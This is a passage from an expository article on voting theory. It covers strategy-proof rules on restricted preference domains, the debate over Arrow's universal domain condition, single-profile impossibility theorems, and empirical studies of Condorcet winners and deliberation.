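Groups of voters cannot gain by lying together under these rules either. This is no longer true when alternatives have several dimensions. Suppose three people vote separately on three projects, and each person values a different project at 3 and the other two at −1 each. Every individual does best by voting honestly on each project, and the majority then rejects all three. But each person would get 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 if all three projects were carried out, so they would all gain if everyone voted yes on every project.

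### Majority rule where a Condorcet winner exists

The Condorcet-winner domain is not a product domain, so a voter's false report may produce a profile at which the Condorcet rule is undefined. Campbell and Kelly therefore consider only false reports that keep the profile inside the domain.

The Condorcet rule is strategy-proof in this sense. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner, and a group of voters of any size, all of whom prefer y to x, submit false rankings. None of them belongs to the majority that prefers x to y, so that majority votes as before and x still beats y. The new profile may have a different Condorcet winner, but it cannot be y.

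Campbell and Kelly acknowledge that the restriction on false reports has a practical drawback, because voters cannot tell whether a ranking is admissible without knowing what everyone else will report.

They prove that, for an odd number of voters and a finite set of at least three alternatives, the Condorcet rule is the only strategy-proof, non-dictatorial resolute rule on this domain that lets every alternative win.

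1. An alternative that everyone ranks first must win, for much the same reason as in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.
2. An alternative x that more than half the voters rank first must win. Since x is the Condorcet winner whatever the other voters report, the profile stays inside the domain for all their possible rankings. If they could ever make x lose, Campbell and Kelly argue, they could make any alternative win. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would then give them a dictator, who would turn out to dictate the whole rule.
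3. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner but the rule elects y. Some voter prefers x to y without ranking x first. If that voter moves x to the top, x remains the Condorcet winner and has one more first place. Working down from a majority of first places, we may assume that x wins at this new profile, so the voter gains by lying.

Campbell and Kelly published a correction to the paper in 2016. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) gives a different proof, deriving the theorem from a more general result.

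Many of Moulin's rules are no longer strategy-proof on the larger domain. For example, a voter can manipulate the rule that elects the leftmost favourite on the line a–b–c when the other two voters rank b first and the voter's own preference is cab, which is not single-peaked on this line. The rule elects b, the voter's last choice, but would elect a if the voter reported abc. Both profiles belong to the domain because b has a majority of first places in each.

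The theorem fails for an even number of voters. The Condorcet winner then leads every rival by at least two votes, and one voter can reduce a lead by at most two. One voter can therefore create a tie but never a different Condorcet winner. A rule that elects b when a is the Condorcet winner, c when b is, and a when c is would therefore be strategy-proof, although it never elects the Condorcet winner. Campbell and Kelly showed that majority rule is again the only non-dictatorial possibility if the rule must also prevent pairs of voters from gaining by misreporting their preferences.

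### What an extension exposes

A Condorcet extension must choose a winner even at profiles with no Condorcet winner. If the extension is resolute, a voter can exploit this choice.

With three voters, suppose the extension elects a at the majority cycle abc, bca, cab. If voter 1's true ranking is acb, the honest profile is acb, bca, cab, and c is the Condorcet winner. Voter 1 can report abc instead, which creates the cycle and elects a. If the extension elects b at the cycle, voter 2 can manipulate in the same way when their true ranking is bac. If it elects c, voter 3 can do so when their true ranking is cba.

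Campbell and Kelly proved in 2002 that every resolute extension has this defect. A group that adopts one is not protected from manipulation even if its true profile has a Condorcet winner, since the opportunity to lie arises at such profiles.

### Randomized rules and slightly larger domains

Randomization does not help much. A randomized rule gives each alternative a probability of winning at every profile. Brandt and colleagues call such a rule strategy-proof if, for every alternative x, no false report gives a voter a higher probability of a result they like at least as much as x. An honest report is then best for a voter, however strongly they prefer some alternatives to others. Gibbard proved in 1977 that if a strategy-proof randomized rule covers all profiles and each of at least three alternatives is certain to win at some profile, the rule must be a random dictatorship, which draws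 a voter with fixed probabilities and elects that voter's favourite.

On the Condorcet-winner domain with an odd number of voters, Brandt and colleagues found that the strategy-proof rules are the mixtures of dictatorships with the Condorcet rule. For three voters, one such mixture elects the Condorcet winner with probability 70% and each voter's favourite with probability 10%.

The Condorcet rule's share must fall to zero once the domain includes a majority cycle. For example, consider the mixture that selects the Condorcet winner with probability 70% and each of three voters' top choices with probability 10%. Suppose its domain also contains the profile (abc, bca, cab). If voter 2 changes bca to cba, c becomes the Condorcet winner, and a wins with probability 10%, through voter 1's share. Voter 2 ranks a last either way, so strategy-proofness requires a to have the same 10% at the cycle.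 Otherwise voter 2 could make a less likely by misreporting. By symmetry, b and c also have 10% each. The three probabilities add up to 30% instead of 100%, so no extension of the mixture is strategy-proof.

Brandt and colleagues proved more generally that only random dictatorships remain on any connected domain that properly contains the Condorcet-winner domain. Roughly, a domain is connected if swapping adjacent alternatives in one voter's ranking at a time can lead from any profile to any other without leaving the domain, and the path need not move an alternative whose position is the same in both profiles. Adding a single profile to the Condorcet-winner domain can be enough to exclude all other rules. But if that profile differs from every other in at least two voters' rankings, no single voter can reach it by lying, and the rule may return anything there.

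The same results hold for even numbers of voters if a fixed extra ranking breaks majority ties. Requiring that groups of voters also cannot gain by misreporting their preferences rules out the mixtures. With three or more voters, only dictatorships and the Condorcet rule then remain on the Condorcet-winner domain.

### Large electorates

In an electorate large enough to treat as a continuum, a single voter has no effect on the result, so a useful definition of strategy-proofness must cover groups. In *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) add this condition to the axioms of their 2008 comparison of voting rules. They first show that a decisive, strategy-proof rule can use only the voters' rankings, apart from exceptional profiles. Under range voting, for instance, where voters grade the candidates out of ten, someone who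 thinks two candidates deserve 8 and 7 does better by giving them 10 and 1.

In the 2008 theorem, rules other than majority rule could satisfy the axioms on some of the sets of rankings where majority rule did. For example, with two alternatives, a rule that elects the one with less support unless voters are unanimous satisfies them. Once strategy-proofness is added, no rule except majority rule satisfies the axioms on any set of rankings. Suppose a rule elects y when 60% of voters prefer x. By anonymity and neutrality, it elects x when 60% prefer y. But if y supporters who make up 20% of the electorate then pretend to prefer x, 60% appear to prefer x, and the rule elects y, the outcome those voters want. With more alternatives, independence reduces the question to the same contest between two. The result with strategy-proofness still holds if only arbitrarily small groups can coordinate.

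Majority rule satisfies all the axioms on a set of rankings if and only if the set is cycle-free, provided that voters who misreport also choose rankings from the set. Dasgupta and Maskin think this assumption suits some decisions. For example, if citizens each name a level of public spending, split the cost equally and accept the median, the ballot allows only single-peaked preferences. In a presidential election, however, voters can submit any ranking, including ones outside the set.

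For that case, Dasgupta and Maskin extend majority rule with a random draw from the Smith set, the smallest group of alternatives whose members each beat everything outside it. They prove that voters with true rankings from a cycle-free set cannot gain even by reporting rankings outside it. This does not contradict Campbell and Kelly's result, because the rule is not resolute and the definition of a gain is narrower. In the three-voter example, voter 1, whose ranking is acb, can replace the winner c with a draw among a, b and c. Dasgupta and Maskin do not count this as a gain, because the draw might elect b, which voter 1 likes less than c. But if voter 1 values a at 10, c at 2 and b at 0, an even draw has an expected value of 4, which is higher than the value of c.

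### Small sets that force a dictator

The two-voter proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem needs only rankings with certain pairs at the top. Call alternatives x and y connected if one admissible ranking puts x first and y second and another puts y first and x second. A set of rankings is linked if we can list the alternatives so that the first two are connected and each later one is connected to at least two earlier ones. Navin Aswal, Shurojit Chatterji and Arunava Sen proved in 2003 that if all voters have the same linked set of admissible rankings, every strategy-proof resolute rule under which every alternative can win is dictatorial.

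With *m* alternatives, a linked set can have as few as 4*m* − 6 rankings, because the list requires 2*m* − 3 connected pairs and each pair needs two rankings.

| Alternatives | Rankings in the smallest linked set | Single-peaked rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 34 | 512 |
| 20 | 74 | 524,288 |

With 20 alternatives, 74 suitable rankings force a dictatorship, while more than half a million single-peaked ones allow all of Moulin's rules. Single-peaked sets are not linked because each alternative is connected only to its neighbours on the line, so each end alternative has only one connection. Adding 36 rankings that connect each alternative to the one two places along makes the set linked, leaving only dictatorships. Barberà and colleagues conclude that the effect of a domain restriction depends more on its structure than on the number of rankings.

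A single restriction on voters' rankings can be enough to allow a strategy-proof rule that is not a dictatorship. Suppose every admissible ranking that puts a first puts b second. A rule can then elect voter 1's favourite, unless it is a, in which case voter 2 chooses between a and b. Voter 2 has no reason to lie about that choice. If voter 2 chooses b, voter 1 gets their second choice and could not get a by reporting a different ranking. For a class of sets of rankings that includes the single-peaked ones, Chatterji and Zeng (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains*, showed that non-dictatorial strategy-proof rules exist exactly when some alternative has the same runner-up in every ranking that puts it first. The rule described here is still nearly a dictatorship, and sharing power more evenly requires further restrictions on the rankings.

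### Semi-single-peaked sets

A ranking of alternatives on a line is semi-single-peaked with respect to a fixed threshold alternative if preference declines at each step from the voter's peak to the threshold and every alternative beyond the threshold ranks below it. Alternatives on the other side of the peak may rank anywhere below the peak. With seven alternatives numbered along the line and the threshold at 4, a voter with peak 2 must rank 2 above 3, 3 above 4, and 4 above 5, 6 and 7. The ranking 2, 1, 3, 4, 7, 5, 6 meets these conditions but is not single-peaked.

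On these sets, placing every phantom at the threshold gives a strategy-proof rule. If the voters' peaks all lie on one side of the threshold, the rule elects the peak nearest the threshold, and otherwise it elects the threshold itself. Suppose the threshold is 4, one voter's peak is 2, and the other voters' peaks are 6 and 7. The rule then elects 4. If the voter with peak 2 reported a peak of 5 or more, the rule would elect 5 or 6, both of which that voter ranks below 4.

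With seven alternatives and the threshold in the middle, 1,164 of the 5,040 rankings are semi-single-peaked, compared with 64 single-peaked ones and a maximum of 100 in any cycle-free set. The semi-single-peaked set therefore allows majority cycles, so an anonymous strategy-proof rule can exist without ruling them out. According to Barberà and colleagues, Chatterji, Remzi Sanver and Sen proved a partial converse in 2013, with trees in place of lines. Suppose a set has enough pairs of rankings that differ only in the order of the top two alternatives. If it admits an anonymous, strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity and depends only on voters' favourites, it must be semi-single-peaked.

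The remaining non-dictatorial sets of preferences that Chatterji and Zeng classify have two thresholds, between which preferences are almost unrestricted. Their example is a railway that crosses a city. Suburban residents judge stations on their own side of the city by distance along the line, but a metro joins all the city stations, so residents may rank those in many different orders. With two voters, any strategy-proof rule that uses only their favourite stations must let one voter dictate the choice among the city stations.

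Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, proved that if every alternative can be a voter's favourite, a set of rankings is single-peaked on a given line exactly when the leftmost-favourite and rightmost-favourite rules are both strategy-proof on it. Without single-peakedness, a voter could gain by misreporting. Suppose a voter with peak t prefers a to b although b lies between t and a, and say a is to the left. If everyone else's peak is b, the leftmost favourite is b, but the voter can get a by reporting it as their peak. For a tree, Bhattacharya and Pramanik use one rule for each end point, which elects the alternative nearest to that end point in the smallest connected part of the tree that contains all the voters' favourites.

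### When rules return ties

To apply the definition of strategy-proofness to correspondences, a theorist must first extend each voter's ranking of alternatives to a ranking of sets of winners. The ranking acb, for example, does not determine whether a voter prefers a three-way tie to a certain victory for c. Under the strictest extension, which goes back to Jerry Kelly in 1977, a voter prefers one set to another only if every alternative in the first is better than every alternative in the second. Voter 1 in the earlier example then has no reason to bring about the tie. Other extensions assume that voters expect a particular way of breaking ties.

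The Duggan–Schwartz theorem of 2000 makes very weak assumptions about these expectations. Its usual form considers optimists, who judge a set by its best member, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. Suppose a correspondence is defined for all preference profiles over at least three alternatives, and each alternative is the only winner at some profile. If neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by lying, there is a voter whose favourite is always among the winners.

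An anonymous correspondence that satisfies these conditions must therefore always include every voter's favourite. The rule that selects exactly the voters' favourites satisfies them, because an optimist's favourite is always selected and a pessimist cannot remove anyone else's. In a large electorate, though, this rule may exclude very few candidates.

Restricting the rankings allows narrower results. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains*, studied single-dipped rankings, also called single-caved. These improve in both directions from a least favourite point on a line, so everyone's favourite is one of the two ends.

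Voters compare sets of alternatives by two principles. The first is that replacing a member with a better alternative improves a set. The second is that adding an alternative better than every member improves a set, and adding one worse than every member worsens it. These principles leave some comparisons open. A voter who ranks the alternatives abcd, from best to worst, may prefer {a, d} to {b, c} because it contains a, or {b, c} to {a, d} because it excludes d.

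To avoid such gaps, Basu Mallik and colleagues require every winner to be some voter's favourite. The result can then only be the left end, the right end, or both. A voter who likes the left end best prefers it alone to a tie, and a tie to the right end alone. The anonymous strategy-proof correspondences are those with two quotas. With ten voters and quotas of 4 and 7, the left end wins alone if at most three voters prefer the right end, both win if four to six do, and the right end wins alone if seven or more do. Groups cannot gain by lying either. Here no voter's favourite is always among the winners, unlike under the rules covered by the Duggan–Schwartz theorem.

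The proof requires only that every voter's favourite is an end of the line, so voters may rank the other alternatives in any order. With six alternatives, this raises the number of admissible rankings from 32 to 240.

Another approach lets voters hold any ranking but restricts how they compare sets. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, consider a committee that draws up a shortlist, perhaps partly by lot, from which someone later picks a winner. Each voter judges a shortlist by the average value of its members, weighted by how likely the voter thinks each is to be chosen. If voters may hold different beliefs about these chances, the only strategy-proof rules that respect unanimity are random dictatorships, and the shortlist always has one name.

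If every voter expects the winner to be drawn from the shortlist with equal probabilities, pairs of voters can share power. The rule draws either one voter or a pair, with fixed probabilities, and shortlists the favourite of each voter drawn. Suppose it draws voters 1, 2 and 3 alone with probabilities 20%, 10% and 10%, voters 1 and 2 together with 20%, and voters 2 and 3 together with 40%. If voters 1 and 2 like a best and voter 3 likes b best, the shortlist is {a} with probability 50%, {b} with 10% and {a, b} with 40%.

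Karmokar and colleagues proved that only these rules remain when there are at most three voters or at least four alternatives. Other rules exist when there are exactly three alternatives and four or more voters. In their four-voter example, two voters like a best, one likes b and one likes c, and an anonymous rule shortlists {b} with probability 9%, {b, c} with 9% and {a, b} with 23%. This rule cannot work by drawing single voters and pairs. If it did, the figures for {b} and {b, c} would mean that it drew each voter and each pair with probability 9%, and {a, b} would have a probability of 18% because two pairs produce it.

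## Is universal domain a reasonable demand?

A group can find a rule that has no dictator and gives nobody a reason to lie if voters hold only single-peaked rankings, but not if they may hold any ranking. Whether the group may assume single-peaked rankings depends on what it can know about its members' rankings before it chooses a rule.

### A rule chosen in advance

Arrow defended universal domain by appealing to ignorance. A group adopts its rule before it collects rankings, so if it wants to assume nothing about its members' tastes, the rule has to cover every profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this account, the domain is large because the group knows little, and reliable knowledge justifies a smaller one. Arrow accepted this. For example, when selfish people divide a pie, the rule need not cover someone who would prefer a smaller slice.

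People who choose an election rule rarely know in advance what preferences voters will have. A city may keep the same rule for decades, with new voters and with candidates nobody had heard of when the city adopted it. If the rule works only for single-peaked profiles and the ballots turn out not to be single-peaked, the city can leave the seat empty or pick a second rule after the count, when everybody knows whom each rule would elect.

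The city could instead reject ballots that are not single-peaked. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) considers requiring everyone to report a single-peaked ranking, and calls the merits of this "somewhat debatable" because it forces some people to misreport. With four candidates on a fixed line, only 8 of the 24 rankings would be valid, so a voter who holds one of the other 16 would have to submit a different one.

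We have reasons to look beyond the actual profile even when a group knows it. The economist Serge Kolm suggested that hypothetical preferences matter when we justify a rule. If a committee appoints the chair's friend, we would like to know whether it would have done so whatever the members wanted. We also have to apply the rule to profiles near the recorded one to find out whether a small error in the ballots could have changed the result.

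### Shared ways of seeing the alternatives

People who disagree about which alternative is best may still agree on what the choice is about. Black observed that in many elections voters judge candidates mainly by how close they are to the voters' own positions on the left-right spectrum. Dasgupta and Maskin apply this to the 2000 US presidential election, in which Nader, Gore, Bush and Pat Buchanan stood in that order from left to right. A Gore supporter might have ranked either Nader or Bush second, but probably would not have ranked Buchanan above Bush, who was closer to Gore.

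Dasgupta and Maskin's other example, the French election of 2002, relies only on a widely shared tendency to rank Le Pen first or last, not on a common line. They remark that this polarization is good for majority rule, whether or not it is good for France.

Both examples describe most voters, but not all. An American who cared mainly about trade might well have put Nader next to Buchanan, since both opposed the free-trade agreements of the 1990s. Some of the roughly one hundred million voters surely did, and a few are enough to take a profile outside the single-peaked domain.

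Dasgupta and Maskin object to the demand that a rule satisfy every axiom at every profile, however unlikely, which is a different demand from Arrow's. A city can agree with them and still want an answer every time. It can elect the majority winner when there is one, write down in advance what happens when there is not, and accept that the second part of its rule will have some defects.

### Does only one profile matter?

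The economist Ian Little raised a more basic objection in 1952. If people's tastes change, we may want a new social ordering, but he saw no reason why it should bear any particular relation to the old one.

Paul Samuelson took up the point in 1967 in defense of welfare economics, which judges how well a society uses and distributes its goods. In 1938 Abram Bergson had proposed expressing such judgments as a function that ranks all possible distributions, and Samuelson had developed the idea. Arrow's theorem seemed to rule such functions out, but Samuelson answered that Bergson needed only one of the 2,197 profiles that three people can form over three alternatives: "It could be any one, but it is only one."

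Sen replied that this concedes universal domain, because a method that has to work for any profile that might arise has to work for all of them. Samuelson's objection was to any condition that links the social orderings at different profiles, such as independence. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, agree with Sen on this and call the argument over the number of profiles a red herring. But they think Samuelson was right about welfare economics.

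Their evidence is a function that covers all ordinary preferences over goods and has no dictator, much like one that Samuelson sketched in 1977. It starts from a reference basket, such as equal numbers of apples and pears. For each person, we find how many of each fruit would satisfy them exactly as well as their share. Society prefers the division in which the lowest of these numbers is higher.

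Suppose Ann finds an apple and a pear equally good. The table covers two cases for Ben: he would give up three apples for a pear, or he would give up three pears for an apple.

| | Ann's share | Ben's share | Ann's number | Ben's number if he prefers pears | Ben's number if he prefers apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 8 apples, 2 pears | 2 apples, 8 pears | 5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Second division | 9 apples, 3 pears | 1 apple, 7 pears | 6 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

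If Ben prefers pears, the lowest number is 5 in the first division and 5.5 in the second, so society prefers the second. If he prefers apples, the lowest numbers are 3.5 and 2.5, so society prefers the first. In both cases Ann prefers the second division and Ben prefers the first, because each gets more fruit that way. The social ranking of the two divisions changes although neither Ann nor Ben has changed their ranking of them, which violates independence. The function uses only what each of them would accept in exchange for their own share, and never compares how happy they are.

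### Impossibility within one profile

Samuelson's argument prompted other economists to look for a single-profile version of Arrow's theorem. Parks (1976), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences*, and Kemp and Ng, in the same year, found one independently of each other. Independence has no effect when there is only one profile, so they replaced it with single-profile neutrality. This condition requires that if everyone who prefers x to y also prefers z to w, and everyone who prefers y to x also prefers w to z, then society must rank x against y as it ranks z against w.

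*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Feldman and Serrano, 2008) gives a short proof for two people. Let person 1 have the ranking abc and person 2 the ranking cab.

1. Both prefer a to b, so by the Pareto property society does too.
2. The two people split in the same way on a against c as on b against c, with person 1 against c and person 2 for it. By neutrality, society must treat the two pairs alike.
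3. Society cannot declare both pairs tied, because a and b would then be tied as well.
4. So one person gets their way on both pairs. By neutrality, that person gets their way on every pair on which the two disagree, and by the Pareto property also on every pair on which they agree. This person is a dictator.

Arrow's proof uses different profiles to get the disagreements it needs. In a single-profile theorem, one profile has to contain them all, with different alternatives supplying different disagreements. Three alternatives are enough for two people, but larger groups need more variety. For example, suppose three people have the rankings abcd, cabd and acdb. Majority rule then gives the ordering acbd, which is neutral and has no dictator. If the third person's ranking becomes bcda, the majorities form a cycle among a, b and c.

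The theorems of the 1970s obtained this variety by requiring many alternatives. In the version by Robert Pollak (1979), every possible profile of three alternatives must appear somewhere among the actual alternatives. Parks noted that a similar condition takes at least 3ⁿ alternatives for *n* people, or 27 for three people and 59,049 for ten. Feldman and Serrano need far fewer. They strengthen neutrality, so that a group that prevails on one pair against everyone else prevails on every pair. They also require that for each group of two or more with this power, some three alternatives divide society as in the majority cycle, with one part of the group ranking them abc, the rest of the group cab, and everyone outside it bca. As in Arrow's proof, one of the group's two parts must then have the same power by itself, and repeating the step leads to a single person.

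Economists can easily assume this much variety, since there are endless ways to distribute goods. An election with five candidates and thousands of voters usually allows much less variety.

### What neutrality adds

Samuelson attacked the neutrality condition with an example about dividing a box of 100 chocolates between two hungry people. Suppose person 1 has all 100, and giving one of them to person 2 would be a good thing. Person 2 favours this change and person 1 opposes it. By neutrality, person 2 must then prevail on every other division, so the best division gives person 2 the whole box.

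Feldman and Serrano answer that society could call the first two divisions equally good. All divisions are then equally good, and no contradiction follows. This works only if the two people must share out the whole box. If they may leave some chocolates uneaten, neutrality makes a 98–2 split and a 97–1 split both as good as a 100–0 split, with person 1's share listed first. But both people prefer 98–2 to 97–1, so those two splits cannot be equally good.

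Neutrality excludes information that we use to judge fairness. A transfer from a rich person to a poor one and a transfer from a poor person to a rich one produce the same pattern of preferences, one person for and one against, so neutrality requires society to approve both or neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore argues that a defender of Bergson and Samuelson can reject neutrality.

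Arrow's theorem does not assume neutrality, but the standard proof derives something close to it from the Pareto property, independence and universal domain when it shows that a group decisive over one pair of alternatives is decisive over every pair. Sen concluded that anyone who objects to neutrality in the single-profile theorems should also object to Arrow's theorem.

The conclusion is also weaker when there is only one profile, because a dictator is just someone whose strict preferences all agree with society's. If three members of a committee of five have the same ranking and the committee follows the majority, all three are dictators in this sense. As the economist Aanund Hylland put it, such a person may simply be on the winning side every time. Feldman and Serrano reply that their variety conditions exclude cases like this committee.

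On balance, the fixed-preferences objection succeeds in welfare economics but does not justify dropping universal domain for elections. An economist judging an existing society knows roughly what people want and who is rich, and so need not treat every pair of distributions alike. Election officials do not know the rankings in advance and know nothing about the voters except their ballots. In that setting, neutrality between candidates is an ordinary requirement of fairness, and the voting rule has to work for more than one profile of rankings.

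### How often real ballots have a majority winner

Universal domain would matter less if awkward profiles never occurred. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) checked four large collections of ranked ballots for a Condorcet winner. The US collection consists of 28 officer elections at the American Psychological Association and public elections from 2004 to 2024. The averages for the online polls cover only polls with a Condorcet winner.

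| Collection | Contests | With a Condorcet winner | Average number of alternatives | Average number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) | 9 | 33 |

Only 16 of the 1,936 elections in the first three rows lack a winner. If all rankings were equally likely, about a quarter of large elections with five candidates would lack one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports a similar rate, 13 out of 1,171. Its database also contains Scottish elections, so it probably overlaps with this one.

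These figures need some qualification. Any candidate whom more than half the voters rank first is a Condorcet winner, so lopsided contests are weak evidence about cycles. Most of the Scottish elections fill several seats. The online polls are a harder test because they have more alternatives and far fewer voters, and more than a quarter of them have no Condorcet winner. Some of these may have ties instead of cycles, since ties are common in small groups, but a rule that elects only the Condorcet winner selects nothing in either case.

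The two American exceptions were close contests. In Ward 2 of Minneapolis in 2021, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had ranked Arab higher instead, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a school board election in Oakland in 2022, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

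Both cities had to fill the seat, and both used instant runoff, which elected Worlobah in Minneapolis and Hutchinson in Oakland. A rule that elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is narrowest would also have elected Hutchinson, but it would have elected Arab instead of Worlobah. So the choice of rule for profiles without a Condorcet winner seldom matters in public elections, but it can change who wins office.

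A Condorcet winner can also exist and lose. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, Andy Montroll would have beaten every rival head to head, but instant runoff elected Bob Kiss. In Alaska's special congressional election of August 2022, the Condorcet winner, Nick Begich, had the fewest first-place votes and was eliminated after the first round. However, *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that instant runoff almost always selects the Condorcet winner in American political elections.

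### How often real rankings fit one line

A majority winner may exist because voters' preferences all fit a single line, or for some other reason. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2022) tested directly for such a line. They turned sports results, music charts and rankings of cities, countries and universities into elections. In a Formula 1 season, for example, the drivers are the candidates and each race is a voter. From each of 12 such sources, they drew 500 elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters.

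Only 79 of these elections were exactly single-peaked, and in 78 of them every voter had the same favourite, so a majority winner was certain anyway. Yet 86% of the elections had a Condorcet winner. If rankings were random, about half of elections would have no Condorcet winner even with only ten candidates. Boehmer and Schaar knew of just one earlier study that measured how far real elections are from being single-peaked, and it found that most were far from it.

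None of these voters is a person marking a ballot, so the data are weak evidence about politics. The gap between the two figures is still what we would expect, because one unusual voter is enough to violate an exact restriction but rarely creates a cycle.

A city would therefore nearly always be right to expect a majority winner, even though its voters' preferences would almost never be exactly single-peaked. It could still need a second rule about once in a hundred elections.

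### Whether discussion helps

Voters who do not at first place the options along the same line may come to do so through discussion. The political scientist William Riker, who thought that cycles undermine the idea of a popular will, accepted in 1982 that discussion might have this effect, but expected it only on minor issues.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested the idea with nine Deliberative Polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups led by neutral moderators, question competing experts, and then answer the original questions again. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy and the 1999 referendum on an Australian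 republic. On each issue, between 132 and 343 people ranked three to five alternatives.

List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked on the same line. When participants strictly rank three alternatives, this share is at least two thirds, because each of the six possible rankings is single-peaked on two of the three possible lines. The minimum falls to one third with four alternatives and 13% with five.

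| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Alternatives | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 4 | 48.6% | +14.1 points |
| Moderate | 3 | 4 or 5 | 30.8% | +11.6 points |
| High | 3 | 3 | 75.1% | −0.6 points |

Across all 13 issues, the average rise was 10 points. The biggest, from 52% to 80%, came when people from the New Haven area considered whether their towns should share property-tax revenue. The four options on that issue have a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

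The chance that two participants had the same favourite fell by almost five points on average and rose on only four issues, so participants did not simply come to agree. List and colleagues think people can agree on a dimension without agreeing on a position. For example, discussion might lead everyone to see coal, gas and wind as steps from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive, while people still choose different steps.

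On the ten issues with suitable factual questions, the share rose by 15 points among participants who were better informed at the end and by 5 among the rest. On the three issues that had already received much public attention, it rose by 8 points among the better informed and fell by 11 among the rest. This suggests that learning played a part, although people who know more may differ in other ways too.

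Most of these polls had no comparison group, but the New Haven poll included an experiment. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first, and the other half discussed the airport first. In each half, the share for revenue sharing rose mostly or entirely around the time of the revenue-sharing discussion, so it is unlikely that the briefing papers or the news caused the change.

No group was fully single-peaked in any of the 26 measurements. The highest share was 83%, for the Australian referendum before discussion. On the British monarchy it was 65%, slightly below the minimum for strict rankings, which is possible because participants could be indifferent. Yet every issue had a Condorcet winner, counting weak ones, both before and after discussion. In simulations by List and colleagues with 101 voters, a winner becomes more likely as the share rises, but these polls already had winners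 before discussion. Discussion changed the winner on eight of the 13 issues.
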